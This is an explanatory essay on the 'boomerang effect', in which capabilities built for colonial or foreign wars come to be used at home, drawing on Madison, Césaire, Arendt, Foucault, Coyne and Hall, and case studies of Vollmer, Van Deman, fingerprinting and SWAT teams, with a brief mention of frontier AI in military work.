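# How capabilities built for foreign enemies come to be used at home, and what this means for AI

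## The claim that tools of war and empire return home

In the boomerang effect, a capability that a government built to use on foreign populations or enemies comes to be used on its own population. The capability may be a weapon, a way of patrolling a city, a legal power to intercept messages or an army. Governments have built such capabilities for colonies, wars and, more recently, counterterrorism. Scholars also call the effect the imperial boomerang, the colonial boomerang or Foucault's boomerang, and Julian Go, a sociologist and historian of policing and empire, calls it "imperial feedback".

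August Vollmer's career is one example of how methods from a foreign war entered American policing. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then fought a guerrilla war against Filipinos who wanted independence. Vollmer served there as a soldier, and in 1905 he became head of police in Berkeley, California. Leading citizens feared that Chinese gangsters were bringing prostitution, opium and gambling dens to town, and they thought a man who had fought guerrillas was the right choice. Vollmer changed the profession so much that historians and police officers still call him the father of modern policing (Rampant, 2023). Go's *The Racist Origins of U.S. Policing* (2020) describes two of the methods that came back, pin mapping (marking incidents on a map so that clusters show up) and mounted units. The army had devised both to monitor and target insurgents, and police reformers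 then used them on minorities in American cities. Vollmer referred constantly to the Philippines as he reshaped police work, according to History News Network's *Yes, American Police Act Like Occupying Armies. They Literally Studied Their Tactics*.

A pin map is harmless, and much of what Vollmer brought home might pass for competent administration. The definition covers only where a capability came from and whom officials now use it on, so whether its return did any harm has to be judged case by case.

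### From Madison to Foucault

The worry is much older than American rule in the Philippines. James Madison raised it on 29 June 1787 at the convention that drafted the United States Constitution, while arguing against the small states' demand for an equal vote. According to his own notes for *Friday, June 29*, he warned that if the union fell apart, each state would come to fear its neighbours. The weaker states would raise regular military forces against sudden attack, others would copy them, and before long every state would have one. War gives the executive "great discretionary powers", he argued, and constant fear of war also tends "to render the head too large for the body". Liberty would not be safe for long alongside a standing army and an overgrown executive, because the forces that states raise against outside enemies "have been always the instruments of tyranny at home".

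In support, Madison said that the Romans made it a maxim to start a war whenever they expected a revolt, and that European rulers had enslaved their peoples with armies kept on the pretext of defending them. He also doubted that even the best-organised absolute monarchy could last without foreign alarms to "tame the people to the domestic yoke". So the speech describes two ways for rulers to control their people, by using the army against them and by keeping them afraid of foreign enemies.

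Madison was arguing in a debate, and he gave each historical example only a sentence or so. He also contradicted his own "always" in his next remarks, where he made an exception of Great Britain, an island that could rely on its navy. In his account the army stands on home soil from the start and only its target changes, whereas in later versions something goes abroad and comes back. That makes "boomerang" a slightly awkward name for what Madison feared, but it still fits the definition, because a government turns on its own people a force that it raised against foreigners.

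The colonial version came from Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique. Césaire's *Discours sur le colonialisme*, which appeared in 1950 and in a revised edition in 1955, is a polemic about what colonising does to the coloniser. Its argument begins with acceptance at home. Each time someone cuts off a head in Vietnam or tortures a prisoner in Madagascar, and France accepts it, Césaire thinks that French society slips a little further towards savagery. Then one fine day the European middle class wakes to "un formidable choc en retour", a tremendous return shock, with secret police at work, prisons filling up and torturers refining their methods. Europeans call this Nazism and wait for it to pass. But they had tolerated it before they suffered it, Césaire writes, because until then its victims were not European. What they cannot forgive Hitler is that he applied to Europe the colonial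 procedures that had until then fallen only on Algerian Arabs, Indian labourers and Black Africans. (The word "boomerang" in English versions of the essay is the translators' choice.)

In Césaire's account, moral habits are the main thing that returns home. He argues that a coloniser who gets used to seeing the other man as a beast, and practises treating him as one, turns into a beast himself. Césaire also mentions procedures, but he does not trace any particular one from a colony to a European police station. His evidence is the conquerors' own words, such as those of a colonel in Algeria who had heads cut off to chase away his dark thoughts, and of a count who reported bringing back a barrelful of ears. These quotations are good evidence of brutality abroad but much weaker evidence that it returned home. Césaire mostly asserts that it did, and he treats the return as unavoidable, writing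 that nobody colonises with impunity. The pattern of European fascism fits that claim badly, because Britain and France had far larger overseas empires than Germany, which had lost its colonies after the First World War.

Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political theorist who had fled to the United States, had at least a partial answer to this difficulty. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she describes two devices by which Europeans ruled their empires: race, which they discovered as a principle of rule in South Africa, and bureaucracy, which they discovered in Algeria, Egypt and India. She had already paired the two in a July 1950 article, *The Imperialist Character*. By bureaucracy she meant government by experts who work in secret, by decree, beyond the reach of parliament and press. Her model is Lord Cromer, British consul general in Egypt from 1883 to 1907, who preferred personal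 influence to any written treaty because he could alter his influence at a moment's notice. In her account, the European "mob" (her word for people cast off by every class) learned from South Africa that a group near the bottom of society could use sheer violence to create a class lower than itself. Arendt calls the African colonies "the most fertile soil" for what later became the Nazi elite.

In Arendt's account, racial ideology and administrative methods can return from the colonies, depending on conditions at home. British statesmen "drew a sharp line between colonial methods and normal domestic policies", and so mostly avoided what she calls the feared boomerang effect. In her example, a British official in India understood that "administrative massacres" could keep the country in the empire, but also that the government departments in London would never back them. Germany and Austria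 had no such line. Their pan-German movements wanted to expand across continental Europe, where no distance separated colony from nation, and this kind of imperialism, she writes, "did not require boomerang effects" to be felt in Europe.

Arendt holds that Nazism owed more to Pan-Germanism than to any other ideology or movement, and that South African racism influenced it only indirectly. Owens, in *Racism in the Theory Canon*, calls Arendt the central theorist of the boomerang effect, yet Arendt gave the overseas boomerang a fairly modest part in her explanation of Nazism. Owens adds that Arendt saw a chasm between the concentration camps of colonial wars and the Nazi gas chambers, which in her view benefited nobody, even their builders. W. E. B. Du Bois had taken the opposite view in the 1940s, writing that there was no Nazi atrocity that Christian Europe had not long practised on people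 of colour. Owens also shows that Arendt's account of South Africa repeats racist stereotypes about Africans, and that Arendt refused to apply her own thesis to the United States. Arendt called imperialism the "one great crime in which America was never involved", a claim refuted by the war Vollmer fought in the Philippines.

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, took up the idea in a lecture on 4 February 1976. He said that colonisation carried European political and legal techniques to other continents, but also brought a series of colonial models back. According to the passage that Columbia Law School quotes from the published lectures, this meant the West could practise "something resembling colonization, or an internal colonialism, on itself". These models are techniques of power, meaning ways of governing and controlling people that work more or less regardless of what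 the officials using them believe. If Europe exported its models first, some apparent colonial imports may be European practices that returned in altered form, which makes it harder to establish where a technique began.

The label "Foucault's boomerang" is based on very little text. *Introducing “Society Must Be Defended”* (Harcourt, 2015) describes the lectures as a whole as concerned with politics as a war between races, the rise of a kind of government that manages birth and death rates across a population, and a modern racism that aims to cleanse a people of its "abnormal" members. Colonisation appears as one example of state racism, alongside Nazism and the Soviet Union. Jadaliyya observes that Foucault said very little about colonialism elsewhere. His 1976 remark suggested a line of research that other people carried out.

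### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on the boomerang effect often conflate three claims: that some capabilities used abroad return home, that using a capability abroad makes its use at home more likely, and that returned capabilities help a few people take or keep power. A writer can prove the first, more modest claim and leave readers believing all three, so it helps to ask what evidence each one requires.

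To show that a capability returned, a historian needs a record of the method or device in foreign use, a later record of it at home, and a link between the two, such as an officer who served in both places, a shipment, or a statute that borrows from an earlier one. One well-documented case is enough to show that some capabilities return. The main mistake is to assume that one method came from another because they are similar. Police in two countries may both adopt horses or bicycles because both have large districts to cover, and a technique may have started at home, travelled out and come back, as Foucault's remark allows. The link is strong in Vollmer's case because he named the source himself.

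Tracing a capability's path home cannot show that foreign use *raised the odds* of domestic use. To show that, a researcher would need a comparison, such as between police forces whose chiefs had served in colonial wars and similar forces whose chiefs had not, or between the same forces before and after the veterans arrived. The researcher would also have to count the capabilities that stayed abroad as carefully as those that came home. In Berkeley, for example, leading citizens already wanted someone to deal with the Chinese newcomers they feared, and they might have found a tough man and adopted harsh methods without any war in the Philippines. Foreign and domestic use may also share a cause, since a government that treats minorities harshly at home is likely to treat foreign subjects harshly too.

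Using force abroad might instead reduce the use of force at home, at least for a while. Césaire quotes Carl Siger, who argued in 1907 that colonies served modern society as a safety valve, an outlet for violent activities that would run into trouble at home. Arendt similarly observes that England's colonial services took away some of the country's "most dangerous elements". Césaire cites Siger as an example of colonial shamelessness and does not refute him, but the safety valve is a real rival hypothesis, and only comparative evidence can rule it out.

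The claim about power concerns an outcome in which a person or small group gains control of a state or society and others can no longer check that control. Linking this outcome to the boomerang effect requires cases in which a leader or faction used a returned capability to win or hold such control, and some reason to think the attempt would have failed, or at least been harder, without it. Rulers who manage with a home-grown secret police count against the claim, or at least show that the boomerang effect is not necessary. Vollmer's pin maps are not a supporting case, because they gave nobody control of California. Madison's standing army is a more serious candidate, and his speech is mostly about this claim.

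Either of these last two claims can be true without the other. An army can close a parliament even if its foreign campaigns did not make domestic deployment more likely. A country's wars might also leave it with rougher, better-armed police who still answer to courts and elected officials, which would be a harm but not a seizure of power.

### The routes of return

A capability needs a carrier to come home, and the carrier largely decides what traces it leaves and what sort of rule could stop it. This carrier is the route of return, and there are four main ones:

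- **People.** Colonial officers, soldiers and police take jobs at home and bring their training and assumptions with them, as Vollmer did.
- **Equipment.** Armies and intelligence agencies pass surplus weapons, aircraft and tracking devices to domestic police, or manufacturers sell the same product to both.
- **Surveillance powers and data.** Officials stretch a legal power that lawmakers meant for foreign targets, or search a database of foreign communications for their own citizens.
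- **Armed forces.** A government deploys whole units on its own streets. This is Madison's case, and it needs the least conversion.

The moral habits Césaire described return partly with people who come home and partly through a public that has learned to accept them, so they don't fit neatly into any one of these routes. This is one reason they are much harder to trace than a shipment of rifles.

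The question now arises for AI because governments have begun to use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in military and intelligence work. A model that can sort intercepted messages from a foreign city can sort messages from a domestic one with little or no change. Older tools of control also needed many soldiers, clerks and police officers, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a newspaper, and AI could take over part of their work.

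## Why a capability built for use abroad is cheap to use at home

A government that wants a new way to control people at home has to invent it, pay for it and defend it against critics. If it has already developed the method for a foreign war, much of that work is done. The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall explain the boomerang effect largely by this advantage in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018). They first published the theory in a 2014 article.

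The theory covers any attempt by a government to shape affairs in another society against the wishes of some of the people there, provided that the government also spends resources on suppressing resistance. Occupations count, as do coups arranged by intelligence agencies. It doesn't matter whether the government means well or succeeds, because Coyne and Hall are interested in the methods of control that officials learn along the way. Officials can also develop such methods while preparing for an intervention that may never happen.

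Officials can experiment abroad because little stops them. A constitution mostly limits what a government may do to its own citizens, and people in an occupied country cannot vote the occupier out. International rules add little restraint. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003 without United Nations authorisation, and suffered no direct penalty. An occupying army can therefore try out curfews, censorship or networks of informers and keep whatever works, with little risk to the officials in charge. The government ends up with trained people, tested equipment and administrative habits that it can use again at home for much less than they cost to create.

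### The four channels

In 2014 the two economists described four channels through which methods of control used abroad come to be used at home. One of them, which they call centralisation, begins as soon as a government decides to intervene abroad. The national government plans and pays for the operation, so it gains control over more money and decisions, and local governments that come to depend on it are less able to check it.

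The human capital channel concerns the people who carry out the intervention. Human capital is economists' term for the knowledge and abilities that make a person productive. An occupation rewards people who are willing to impose orders on a hostile population and good at watching, bribing, censoring or imprisoning those who resist. Some arrive with these skills, and the rest have good reason to acquire them. Working in an organisation for years also changes what people believe, fear and think worth proposing.

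These people later take jobs at home, in government or in private firms, and change how their new employers work. This is the administrative dynamics channel. Sometimes an employer hires a known expert in, say, surveillance. Sometimes the influence is harder to see, because practices that a person would once have found repugnant have come to feel normal. As evidence that people move from the armed forces to private firms, the economists cite a report on the 108 three- and four-star generals and admirals who retired between 2009 and 2011, 70 per cent of whom took jobs with defence contractors or consultants. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of those jobs, such as at a firm that builds submarines, wouldn't draw on experience of running a curfew.

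The physical capital channel is equipment such as surveillance devices, crowd-control gear and weapons. It works together with human capital, since a tracking system is more useful to a police force that can hire someone who has used one.

By 2018 the theory had three channels, and centralisation had become a background condition. In a review of the book, O'Connor names two domestic conditions that make methods used abroad more likely to return: citizens' fear of outsiders and the consolidation of state power in pursuit of security. Foreign intervention strengthens both, so under the theory each intervention makes the country more receptive to the methods of the next.

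How much comes home, and how fast, depends partly on the method. King Leopold II of Belgium controlled the Congo Free State through mutilation and murder, methods he could not easily have used in Belgium, where everyone would have seen them. Less visible technology comes home more easily because voters can't object to what they don't notice. The outcome also depends on what judges consider lawful and what voters will tolerate. Officials are much more likely to bring a method home if they believe the enemy is already inside the country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government was looking for terrorists who fitted no single profile. Any resident might be one, so the government had an immediate use at home for methods it had aimed at foreigners.

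### The cost argument in numbers

Coyne and Hall offer no equation, but a simple inequality can express the cost part of their argument. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. Officials launch a domestic programme when

*benefit to officials > development cost + running cost + expected legal and political cost*

The last term is the damage officials would suffer if courts, voters or the press turned against the programme, multiplied by the chance of that happening. For example, if a scandal would do them 100 units of damage and has a one-in-five chance of happening, the expected damage is 20 units.

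Suppose a surveillance programme is worth 100 to officials but would cost 80 to develop and 30 to run, with another 20 in expected damage from scandal. The total of 130 exceeds the programme's value, so officials do not go ahead. If the army has already developed the same system for a war, officials need to spend only 10 to adapt it. The total falls to 60 and the programme goes ahead, even though nobody at home has become more ruthless or more frightened. Taxpayers have still paid the 80, but as part of a war budget, so the minister or police chief who wants the system does not have to request that money.

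| Situation | Benefit | Development or adaptation | Running | Legal and political | Total cost | Launched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to develop, no foreign use | 100 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 130 | No |
| Same system after foreign use | 100 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| Cheap to develop, no foreign use | 100 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 65 | Yes |
| After foreign use, but high legal cost | 100 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 110 | No |

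Foreign use makes little difference when a capability is cheap to develop. A programme that costs 15 to develop would go ahead without a war, so a war that cuts the cost to 10 doesn't change the outcome. Vollmer's pin maps are probably an example, since any police chief with a map and a box of pins could have made one.

Foreign use also makes no difference when the legal and political penalty for domestic use is high enough. If the penalty is 70, the programme is not worth running at home even after the army has paid for its development. This is roughly why Leopold's methods stayed in the Congo. A country can therefore keep a capability and still prevent its use at home, if its courts and voters impose a high enough penalty on the officials who order it. But officials have to expect the penalty, and even a severe one may have little effect on their decision if they think they can keep the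 programme secret.

With the costs in the first two rows, foreign use decides the outcome only when the benefit to officials is more than 60 and no more than 130. Below that range, officials would not want the programme even at the reduced price, and above it they would have built it without any foreign use. So the theory, in this form, applies to programmes that officials want but would not pay full price for. The range is wide when a capability is expensive to develop and cheap to adapt, and it almost disappears when the two costs are close.

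Capabilities brought home can also be hard to spot in a government's accounts. In the example, domestic spending rises by only 40. Coyne and Hall complain that economists usually measure the growth of government by its scale, meaning its budget and staff, and neglect its scope, the range of things it does. A government can do much more to its citizens without spending more, especially as technology makes control cheaper.

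The example changes only the development cost, but a foreign intervention may also change the other terms. Practice can reduce running costs. Officials used to a method may underestimate how badly the public will react to it. A public that cheered the method abroad may accept it calmly at home, which was Césaire's point about France. Legal and political obstacles can also grow if reports of abuse abroad make a method notorious before anyone tries it at home. A programme that passes the test can also be good for the public, as a cheaper way of catching murderers would be.

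### Armies, fleets and files

The adaptation cost of 10 was an assumption, and the real cost varies enormously between capabilities. A capability is redeployable if officials can use it against the home population with little change. The standard contrast is between an army, which is redeployable, and a battle fleet, which is not.

In *Federalist, no. 41*, a January 1788 essay defending the proposed Constitution, Madison treated the army and the navy very differently. He called a standing army dangerous, though perhaps necessary, and wanted precautions against it. The most important was the union itself, as he had argued at the convention. The next best was the rule that Congress could fund an army for at most two years at a time, so its supporters would have to keep persuading Congress to renew the funding. He saw no such need for the navy, whose guns, he wrote, "can never be turned by a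 perfidious government against our liberties".

Madison's "never" is too strong, as the same essay shows. He warns New Yorkers that their great port is almost a hostage to foreign enemies and pirates, and that a navigable river runs more than fifty leagues into the state. If enemy ships could extort obedience from New York, an American government's ships could too. But a fleet cannot search houses, arrest a newspaper editor or collect taxes in a hill town. For that, the government would have to send the crews ashore with rifles and use them as an army.

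European history gives the idea some support. In a 1906 lecture, translated into Spanish as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (2006), the German historian Otto Hintze argued that absolutism (rule by a monarch whom no parliament can check) grew up together with the standing army on the European continent. Kings created these armies for foreign policy, but the armies also maintained and extended royal power at home, until domestic resistance became impossible. England, protected by the sea, needed a navy more than a large army and did not develop absolutism.

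Hintze found that the Prussian army had also reshaped the civil government. The provincial police authorities grew out of the officials who had supplied the troops, former officers became councillors and even ministers, and retired sergeants and disabled veterans filled the lower posts. This fits what Coyne and Hall call administrative dynamics, though it happened two centuries before their own examples.

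But England and the continent differed in more than ships, and Hintze himself gives the external situation as the main explanation. An island that fears no invasion can do without a large army, and its king has fewer emergencies with which to justify new taxes and powers. That safety may explain both why England had no large army and why its parliament survived, in which case the harmlessness of ships at home explains little. Austria and Spain showed the same tendencies as France and Prussia without the same results, so a land army did not guarantee a strong absolutist state.

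An army is easy to redeploy at home because it can go wherever people live and needs little more than new orders. But the soldiers have to be willing to follow those orders. Eighteenth-century Prussia recruited many foreigners, and Hintze connects the later change to universal military service with pressure for constitutional liberty. Conscripts who expect to return to their own towns are probably harder to use against those towns than hired strangers are. An army on the streets is also impossible to hide. For both reasons, using an army at home may carry a high political risk even though it takes little adaptation.

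An intercept station, which collects radio or cable messages, can be even easier to use at home if it already picks up domestic traffic. A tap on an international cable collects citizens' messages alongside foreigners', so the operators need only change the list of names or numbers they search for, and they may need fewer translators. Nobody outside the station sees any difference, so the expected political damage is small for as long as the change stays secret. A listening post on a foreign border, by contrast, may pick up almost no domestic traffic, and officials would have to build another one at home.

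A fingerprint file consists of a method and a set of records. The method, which includes the classification system, the cards and the trained clerks, works on any population, but the records cover only the people whose prints officials have taken, so prints from an occupied country will identify few suspects at home. Officials who bring the method home therefore spend almost nothing on development, but they have to collect new prints person by person, and each new group they want to fingerprint may object. This makes the file more expensive to run and politically harder to use, whereas the cable tap already has domestic data flowing through it.

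### Whether cost is what decides

A theory based on cost may give too little weight to what officials want and what the public demands. A government that badly wants to watch its citizens will pay the full 130, and one that doesn't want to will leave even a free surveillance system unused. Coyne and Hall's own surveillance case supports this objection. Ralph Van Deman, an army officer, came home from the Philippines in 1902 with the skills to run an intelligence service, but the army did not give him one until May 1917. The United States had entered the First World War the month before, which created the demand.

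Coyne and Hall accept much of this. They distinguish theories in which government grows because voters or interest groups demand it from theories in which officials expand it whatever citizens want. They write that the evidence on both is mixed and that both processes may operate at once. They also accept that a domestic crisis can enlarge the state's powers without any foreign intervention. They can grant that a programme must have a benefit and still hold that more programmes satisfy the inequality when the cost is lower.

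They can also reply that foreign intervention creates some of the demand for control. Fear of an outside enemy makes citizens more willing to accept control, and returning specialists add to the demand. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group that welcomed the 2014 article, expects these specialists to lobby for more control once they hold prominent jobs. This is plausible, and Van Deman did lobby senior officers and the secretary of war. But this reply makes the theory harder to test. If foreign wars both increase the demand for control and make it easier to supply, a domestic programme that follows a war is evidence for either explanation. And because the theory allows for delays of decades, its defenders can always say that a missing programme is still to come.

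Comparing capabilities within a single country could help separate the effect of cost from that of public fear. After a war, a government has many capabilities it could bring home, and the public's fear is the same whichever one officials consider. If cost matters, officials should bring home capabilities that need little adaptation more often than similarly useful ones that need a lot. Coyne and Hall do not make this comparison. They chose surveillance, militarised policing, drones and torture for their relevance to current debates, and they describe the cases as illustrations, not tests of the theory. By their account all four came home, so the cases cannot show how many other capabilities stayed abroad, or why.

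## Return through people: colonial officers, soldiers and police

A method that a soldier or colonial official brings home falls out of use when he retires, unless colleagues copy it. August Vollmer's methods stayed in use after his death, which is partly why he appears in almost every account of the boomerang effect. But writers disagree about how much he learned in the Philippines.

### What Vollmer brought back

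Julian Go traces Vollmer's police methods in Berkeley directly to the American army's campaign on Luzon, the main Philippine island. In his account, the army stopped marching in formation against Filipino rebels and sent out small mobile units, which used pinned maps to find rebel camps. Go writes in *The Colonial Origins of the UChicago Police* (2023) that officers hand-picked Vollmer for one of these units, which was meant to push into the interior and capture rebel leaders. In Berkeley, Vollmer put his whole force on bicycles, and in Los Angeles in the early 1920s he created a unit that patrolled by car. In a 2020 essay reprinted by Al Majalla, Go quotes Vollmer telling his men before a raid that "concentration of force is supremely important in military science". Vollmer called pin mapping "the art of making war on the map".

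City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, has published a long attack on this account. It objects that Vollmer served only one year in the Philippines, mostly on a gunboat whose expedition was seeking help from the Macabebes, a pro-American group. Both may be describing the same service, since a gunboat crew sent to find allies could also be a small mobile unit pushing inland. Go also says Vollmer policed Manila, but City Journal finds evidence only of routine patrols there.

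The dates are a bigger problem for Go's argument. Vollmer left the army in August 1899. The Filipino army did not break up into guerrilla bands until that November, and the brutal campaign on the island of Samar, in which Go says the army used pin maps, came two years later. So Vollmer cannot have learned first-hand whatever the army worked out during the main guerrilla phase. He could have learned it later from other veterans or from reading. The methods would still have come back from the Philippines, but his own service would explain less of their return.

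The evidence is better for the mobile units. According to The American Interest's *August Vollmer* (2020), Willard Oliver writes that Vollmer created them to treat robberies as "insurgent strikes" like those he had faced in the Philippines. Oliver, a former police officer who wrote an admiring biography of Vollmer, has no obvious interest in proving Go right. City Journal replies that neither major biography presents military service as a major motive for Vollmer's police career. That may be true, but he could still have borrowed army methods after joining the police for other reasons. City Journal also concedes that the crime maps were a military-like tactic, and that in Los Angeles Vollmer used them to station a roving squad near banks that robbers often targeted.

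Vollmer's first campaigns in Berkeley included raids on Chinese gambling houses, and his men arrested foreigners at a higher rate than native-born residents. Go interprets this as reflecting a colonial view of race. City Journal says that Vollmer ordered raids on Chinese-run opium dens only after strong pressure from the community, and the two accounts could both be true. The war was only one reason Vollmer got the job. According to Oliver, local Republicans noticed him after he jumped aboard a runaway railway car and stopped it just short of a full passenger train.

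Vollmer also rejected some of the army's methods. American soldiers in the Philippines had used the "water cure", forcing water down a prisoner's throat to make him talk, and early in the twentieth century investigators found police in some Midwestern cities doing the same. Vollmer banned torture in Berkeley and campaigned against the "third degree", the beating of suspects for confessions. The Midwestern officers are unnamed, so it is harder to show that any of them learned the technique from the war. But a veteran can know what an army does to prisoners and refuse to do it at home, so the presence of trained people does not by itself determine which methods return.

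### From one police chief to a profession

Police forces across the country hired Vollmer as an adviser, and he held a conference in Chicago where police officials shared their practices. In 1929 the University of Chicago's new president hired him as a professor of police administration, the first at any American university according to Go. The method could now spread without veterans, because a recruit could learn pin mapping in a classroom without knowing it had been used on Filipinos.

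Other veterans besides Vollmer ran police forces. James Robinson, who became Philadelphia's police chief in 1912, founded an academy, drilled his men and wrote them a manual modelled on the army's. He also raided Black neighbourhoods disproportionately. In the 1920s Smedley Butler, a Marine officer who had served in the Philippines, Haiti and Nicaragua, set up military-style checkpoints in the same city and sent armed mobile units on hundreds of raids.

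Go's *The Imperial Origins of American Policing*, published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2020, argues that veterans supplied the methods and that racial beliefs made those methods seem suitable for use at home. Reformers who thought of Filipinos as naturally violent and criminal thought much the same of American minorities. Without that belief, a police chief who knew how to hunt guerrillas might have seen no reason to use the same methods on burglars.

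American police had military habits well before 1898, however. Jacobin's *American Police Have Always Been Militarized* (2022) describes regular club drill in Boston in the 1880s, and a New York commissioner, Abram Duryée, who liked to drill his men to exhaustion. Duryée had been a Civil War general, so he too brought military habits into policing, but from a war between Americans. Miller, reviewing Go's later book in *Julian Go, Policing Empires*, points out that Savannah, Georgia, had mounted police in the 1850s. He traces that force to slave patrols and, through them, to the British Caribbean, which gives it a different kind of colonial origin. He thinks fear of crime and an inefficient police are enough to explain New York's turn towards a more military force in the same decade.

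Drill and horses are therefore weak evidence that Vollmer brought police methods back from the Philippines. Pin maps and fast-moving squads are stronger evidence, because he and his biographer both described them in terms of war. Much of the rest of his programme, such as call boxes, crime laboratories and college courses, can be explained without any colonial influence.

### Card files and fingerprints

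In *Policing America's Empire* (2009), the historian Alfred McCoy tells a similar story about surveillance. American officials in Manila faced a resistance that hid among people whose languages and family ties they barely understood. They built a colonial police force, the Philippine Constabulary, with a network of spies, while the army compiled its own files. Ralph Van Deman, who worked in army intelligence there, kept cards recording the finances, loyalties and relatives of influential Filipinos.

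When Van Deman finally got his own intelligence service in 1917, he did the same kind of work at home. The service cooperated with the American Protective League, whose hundreds of thousands of volunteers reported on neighbours they suspected of disloyalty. After he retired in 1929, he went on collecting files on suspected subversives from his house in San Diego and exchanged information with the police, the military and the FBI. A government can close an intelligence office or cut its budget, but the people who worked there keep their knowledge and contacts, and may carry on as private citizens.

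The link in Van Deman's case is one man who did similar work in Manila and the United States. Card indexes were already common in offices, libraries and businesses by 1900, but he could bring back from Manila the practice of keeping files on a whole society's leading figures before they had done anything wrong.

Fingerprinting took a clearer path through the British Empire. In 1858 William Herschel, a British official in Bengal, took a contractor's handprint to stop him from denying his signature, and he later used fingerprints to identify pensioners and prisoners. Detectives, though, needed a way to find a matching print among thousands of cards. In the 1890s Edward Henry, the head of police in Bengal, and two of his Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, worked out a filing system that made this possible.

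Their system sorts people by which fingers have a whorl, a pattern of ridges that circle a centre. The clerk numbers the fingers from one to ten, starting with the right thumb, and groups them in order into five pairs. A whorl on either finger of the first pair counts 16, and whorls in the following pairs count 8, 4, 2 and 1. Any other pattern counts zero. The clerk adds up the values for the even-numbered and odd-numbered fingers separately, then adds one to each total. Each total can take 32 values, so the cards fall into 32 × 32 = 1,024 groups. Someone whose only whorl is on the right thumb has an even total of 1 and an odd total of 17, so a clerk looking for their card needs to search only the group filed under that pair of numbers.

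The government of India adopted the system in 1897. Henry moved to London in 1901 as an assistant commissioner at Scotland Yard, the headquarters of the Metropolitan Police, and opened its fingerprint bureau that July. This is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets, because the same man introduced the same method in both places within a few years.

The method came only partly from Bengal. Henry also drew on the work of Francis Galton, a scientist in London who had published a study of fingerprint patterns in 1892. London's police were already measuring repeat offenders' bodies to recognise them, and wanted a better method. Miller prefers the word "feedback" to "boomerang" for colonial policing in general, because officials modify methods in both directions, and fingerprinting fits that description. Harvard Kennedy School's *A discussion with Julian Go* (2025) lists fingerprinting with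 tear gas and snatch squads as tactics that police imported from the colonies. Unlike the other two, fingerprinting can clear an innocent suspect as well as convict a guilty one.

### Vietnam and the first SWAT teams

In 1967 John Nelson, a Los Angeles police officer who had fought in Vietnam, helped to create what Go calls the first American SWAT team. SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams are small, heavily armed and trained for situations that ordinary patrol officers cannot handle. According to the essay in Al Majalla, Nelson had compared the riots in Watts, Detroit and Newark with anticolonial insurgencies in Vietnam and British Africa. He concluded that units like the military's force reconnaissance teams, which scout and fight in small groups, would help to put down riots at home. The department filled its first teams with volunteers who had military experience.

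Nelson's comparison is valuable evidence because it shows both who borrowed the idea and why. But Los Angeles also had domestic reasons to want such a unit. During the Watts riot of 1965, the police reported sniper fire that they were poorly prepared to meet, and a year later a gunman on a tower at the University of Texas kept officers at bay for an hour and a half. Daryl Gates, the senior officer who took up Nelson's idea and later ran the department, was not a Vietnam veteran. The department was already looking for a model, and the war supplied one, along with men who had practised it.

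The teams then spread far beyond Los Angeles. Kraska and Kappeler, in *Militarizing American Police*, surveyed every police department serving a city of at least 50,000 people. They found that paramilitary units had become more numerous, more active and a normal part of policing, and that they had a direct link to the armed forces. But a department that set up a team in the 1980s could copy Los Angeles, so the growth in numbers does not measure how much Vietnam veterans brought with them.

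Go also describes Jon Burge, a Chicago officer who reportedly led colleagues in torturing about 100 Black suspects, using electric shocks. Burge had served in Vietnam with the Ninth Infantry Division, where, Go writes, he "likely learned" to use the technique on prisoners. His service put him near the practice but doesn't show that he learned or used it there, and the link is much less well documented than Henry's work in Bengal.

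People can also bring back methods from other countries' conflicts. According to Go, thousands of American police officials have visited Israel for training since 2001. One county sheriff who watched Israeli forces make arrests remarked, "We'd be in jail if we did something like that here." He apparently thought that American law would punish him for using the same method, which is the kind of legal deterrent Coyne and Hall's theory describes.

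### The war that sent home the most veterans

If veterans alone were enough to militarise the police, the Second World War should have done it more thoroughly than the Philippines or Vietnam. Schrader (2021), in *Cops at War*, estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of American police joined the armed forces during the war. By the 1950s at least a fifth of police officers, and possibly a third, were veterans of the war or of the occupations that followed. These figures are estimates from partial records, because no national agency counted. New York had appointed 2,000 new officers by the autumn of 1946, all of them recently discharged veterans.

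Schrader finds that the war mainly spread professionalisation among police departments: independence from party bosses, stricter training and discipline, and reliance on science and technology. The result was not militarisation as critics now use the word, meaning that police adopt military gear, weapons, vehicles, surveillance technology and tactics. Reformers had been pushing for professionalisation since the 1920s, with patchy results. Wartime shortages of men forced departments to become more efficient, and the FBI and the police chiefs' association gave them all the same advice.

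Policing did become more military in some ways as veterans came home in the 1940s. Discipline and training became more like the army's, and some departments received surplus military weapons. Schrader argues that later militarisation built on these changes.

The military also learned from civilian police, who taught traffic control to the military police, the branch that keeps order among soldiers. Honolulu officers trained marines in criminal investigation. By March 1944, one in six of the new military police at one training centre had been civilian police before the war. For those who went back to their old jobs, some of the knowledge they brought home had originally come from civilian police.

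### Why some veterans changed policing more than others

The disagreement is partly about words. Go counts academies, drill and manuals as militarisation when Robinson introduced them in Philadelphia, whereas Schrader calls much the same things professionalisation when they spread in the 1940s. By Go's standard, the Second World War militarised the police too. Higate (2025), in *Policing Empires*, an otherwise enthusiastic review of Go's book, complains that Go uses "militarization" as a catch-all for any military practice the police adopt. A narrower test would help, and it could draw on Regan (2020), who sees the fundamental danger in police treating some groups of citizens as enemies who are not owed the concern that fellow citizens deserve. An entrance exam borrowed from the army would not meet that test, but Vollmer came closer when, as chief, he told his men they were at war with "the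 enemies of society".

Changing the definition doesn't remove the whole difference, because in Schrader's account the 1940s produced no equivalent of the SWAT team. Go told Steimer (2023), in *Imperialism abroad, policing at home fundamentally connected, says researcher*, that police militarise when they "perceive a racialized threat to order". The 1940s are a hard test of that explanation because both the perceived threat and the veterans were present. Police leaders feared Black political militancy, Harlem rose up in 1943 after a white officer shot a Black military policeman, and experts predicted a crime wave when the soldiers came home. Yet, according to Schrader, police experience with Black militancy at home came to supply lessons for use overseas, so the transfer ran in the opposite direction to the boomerang.

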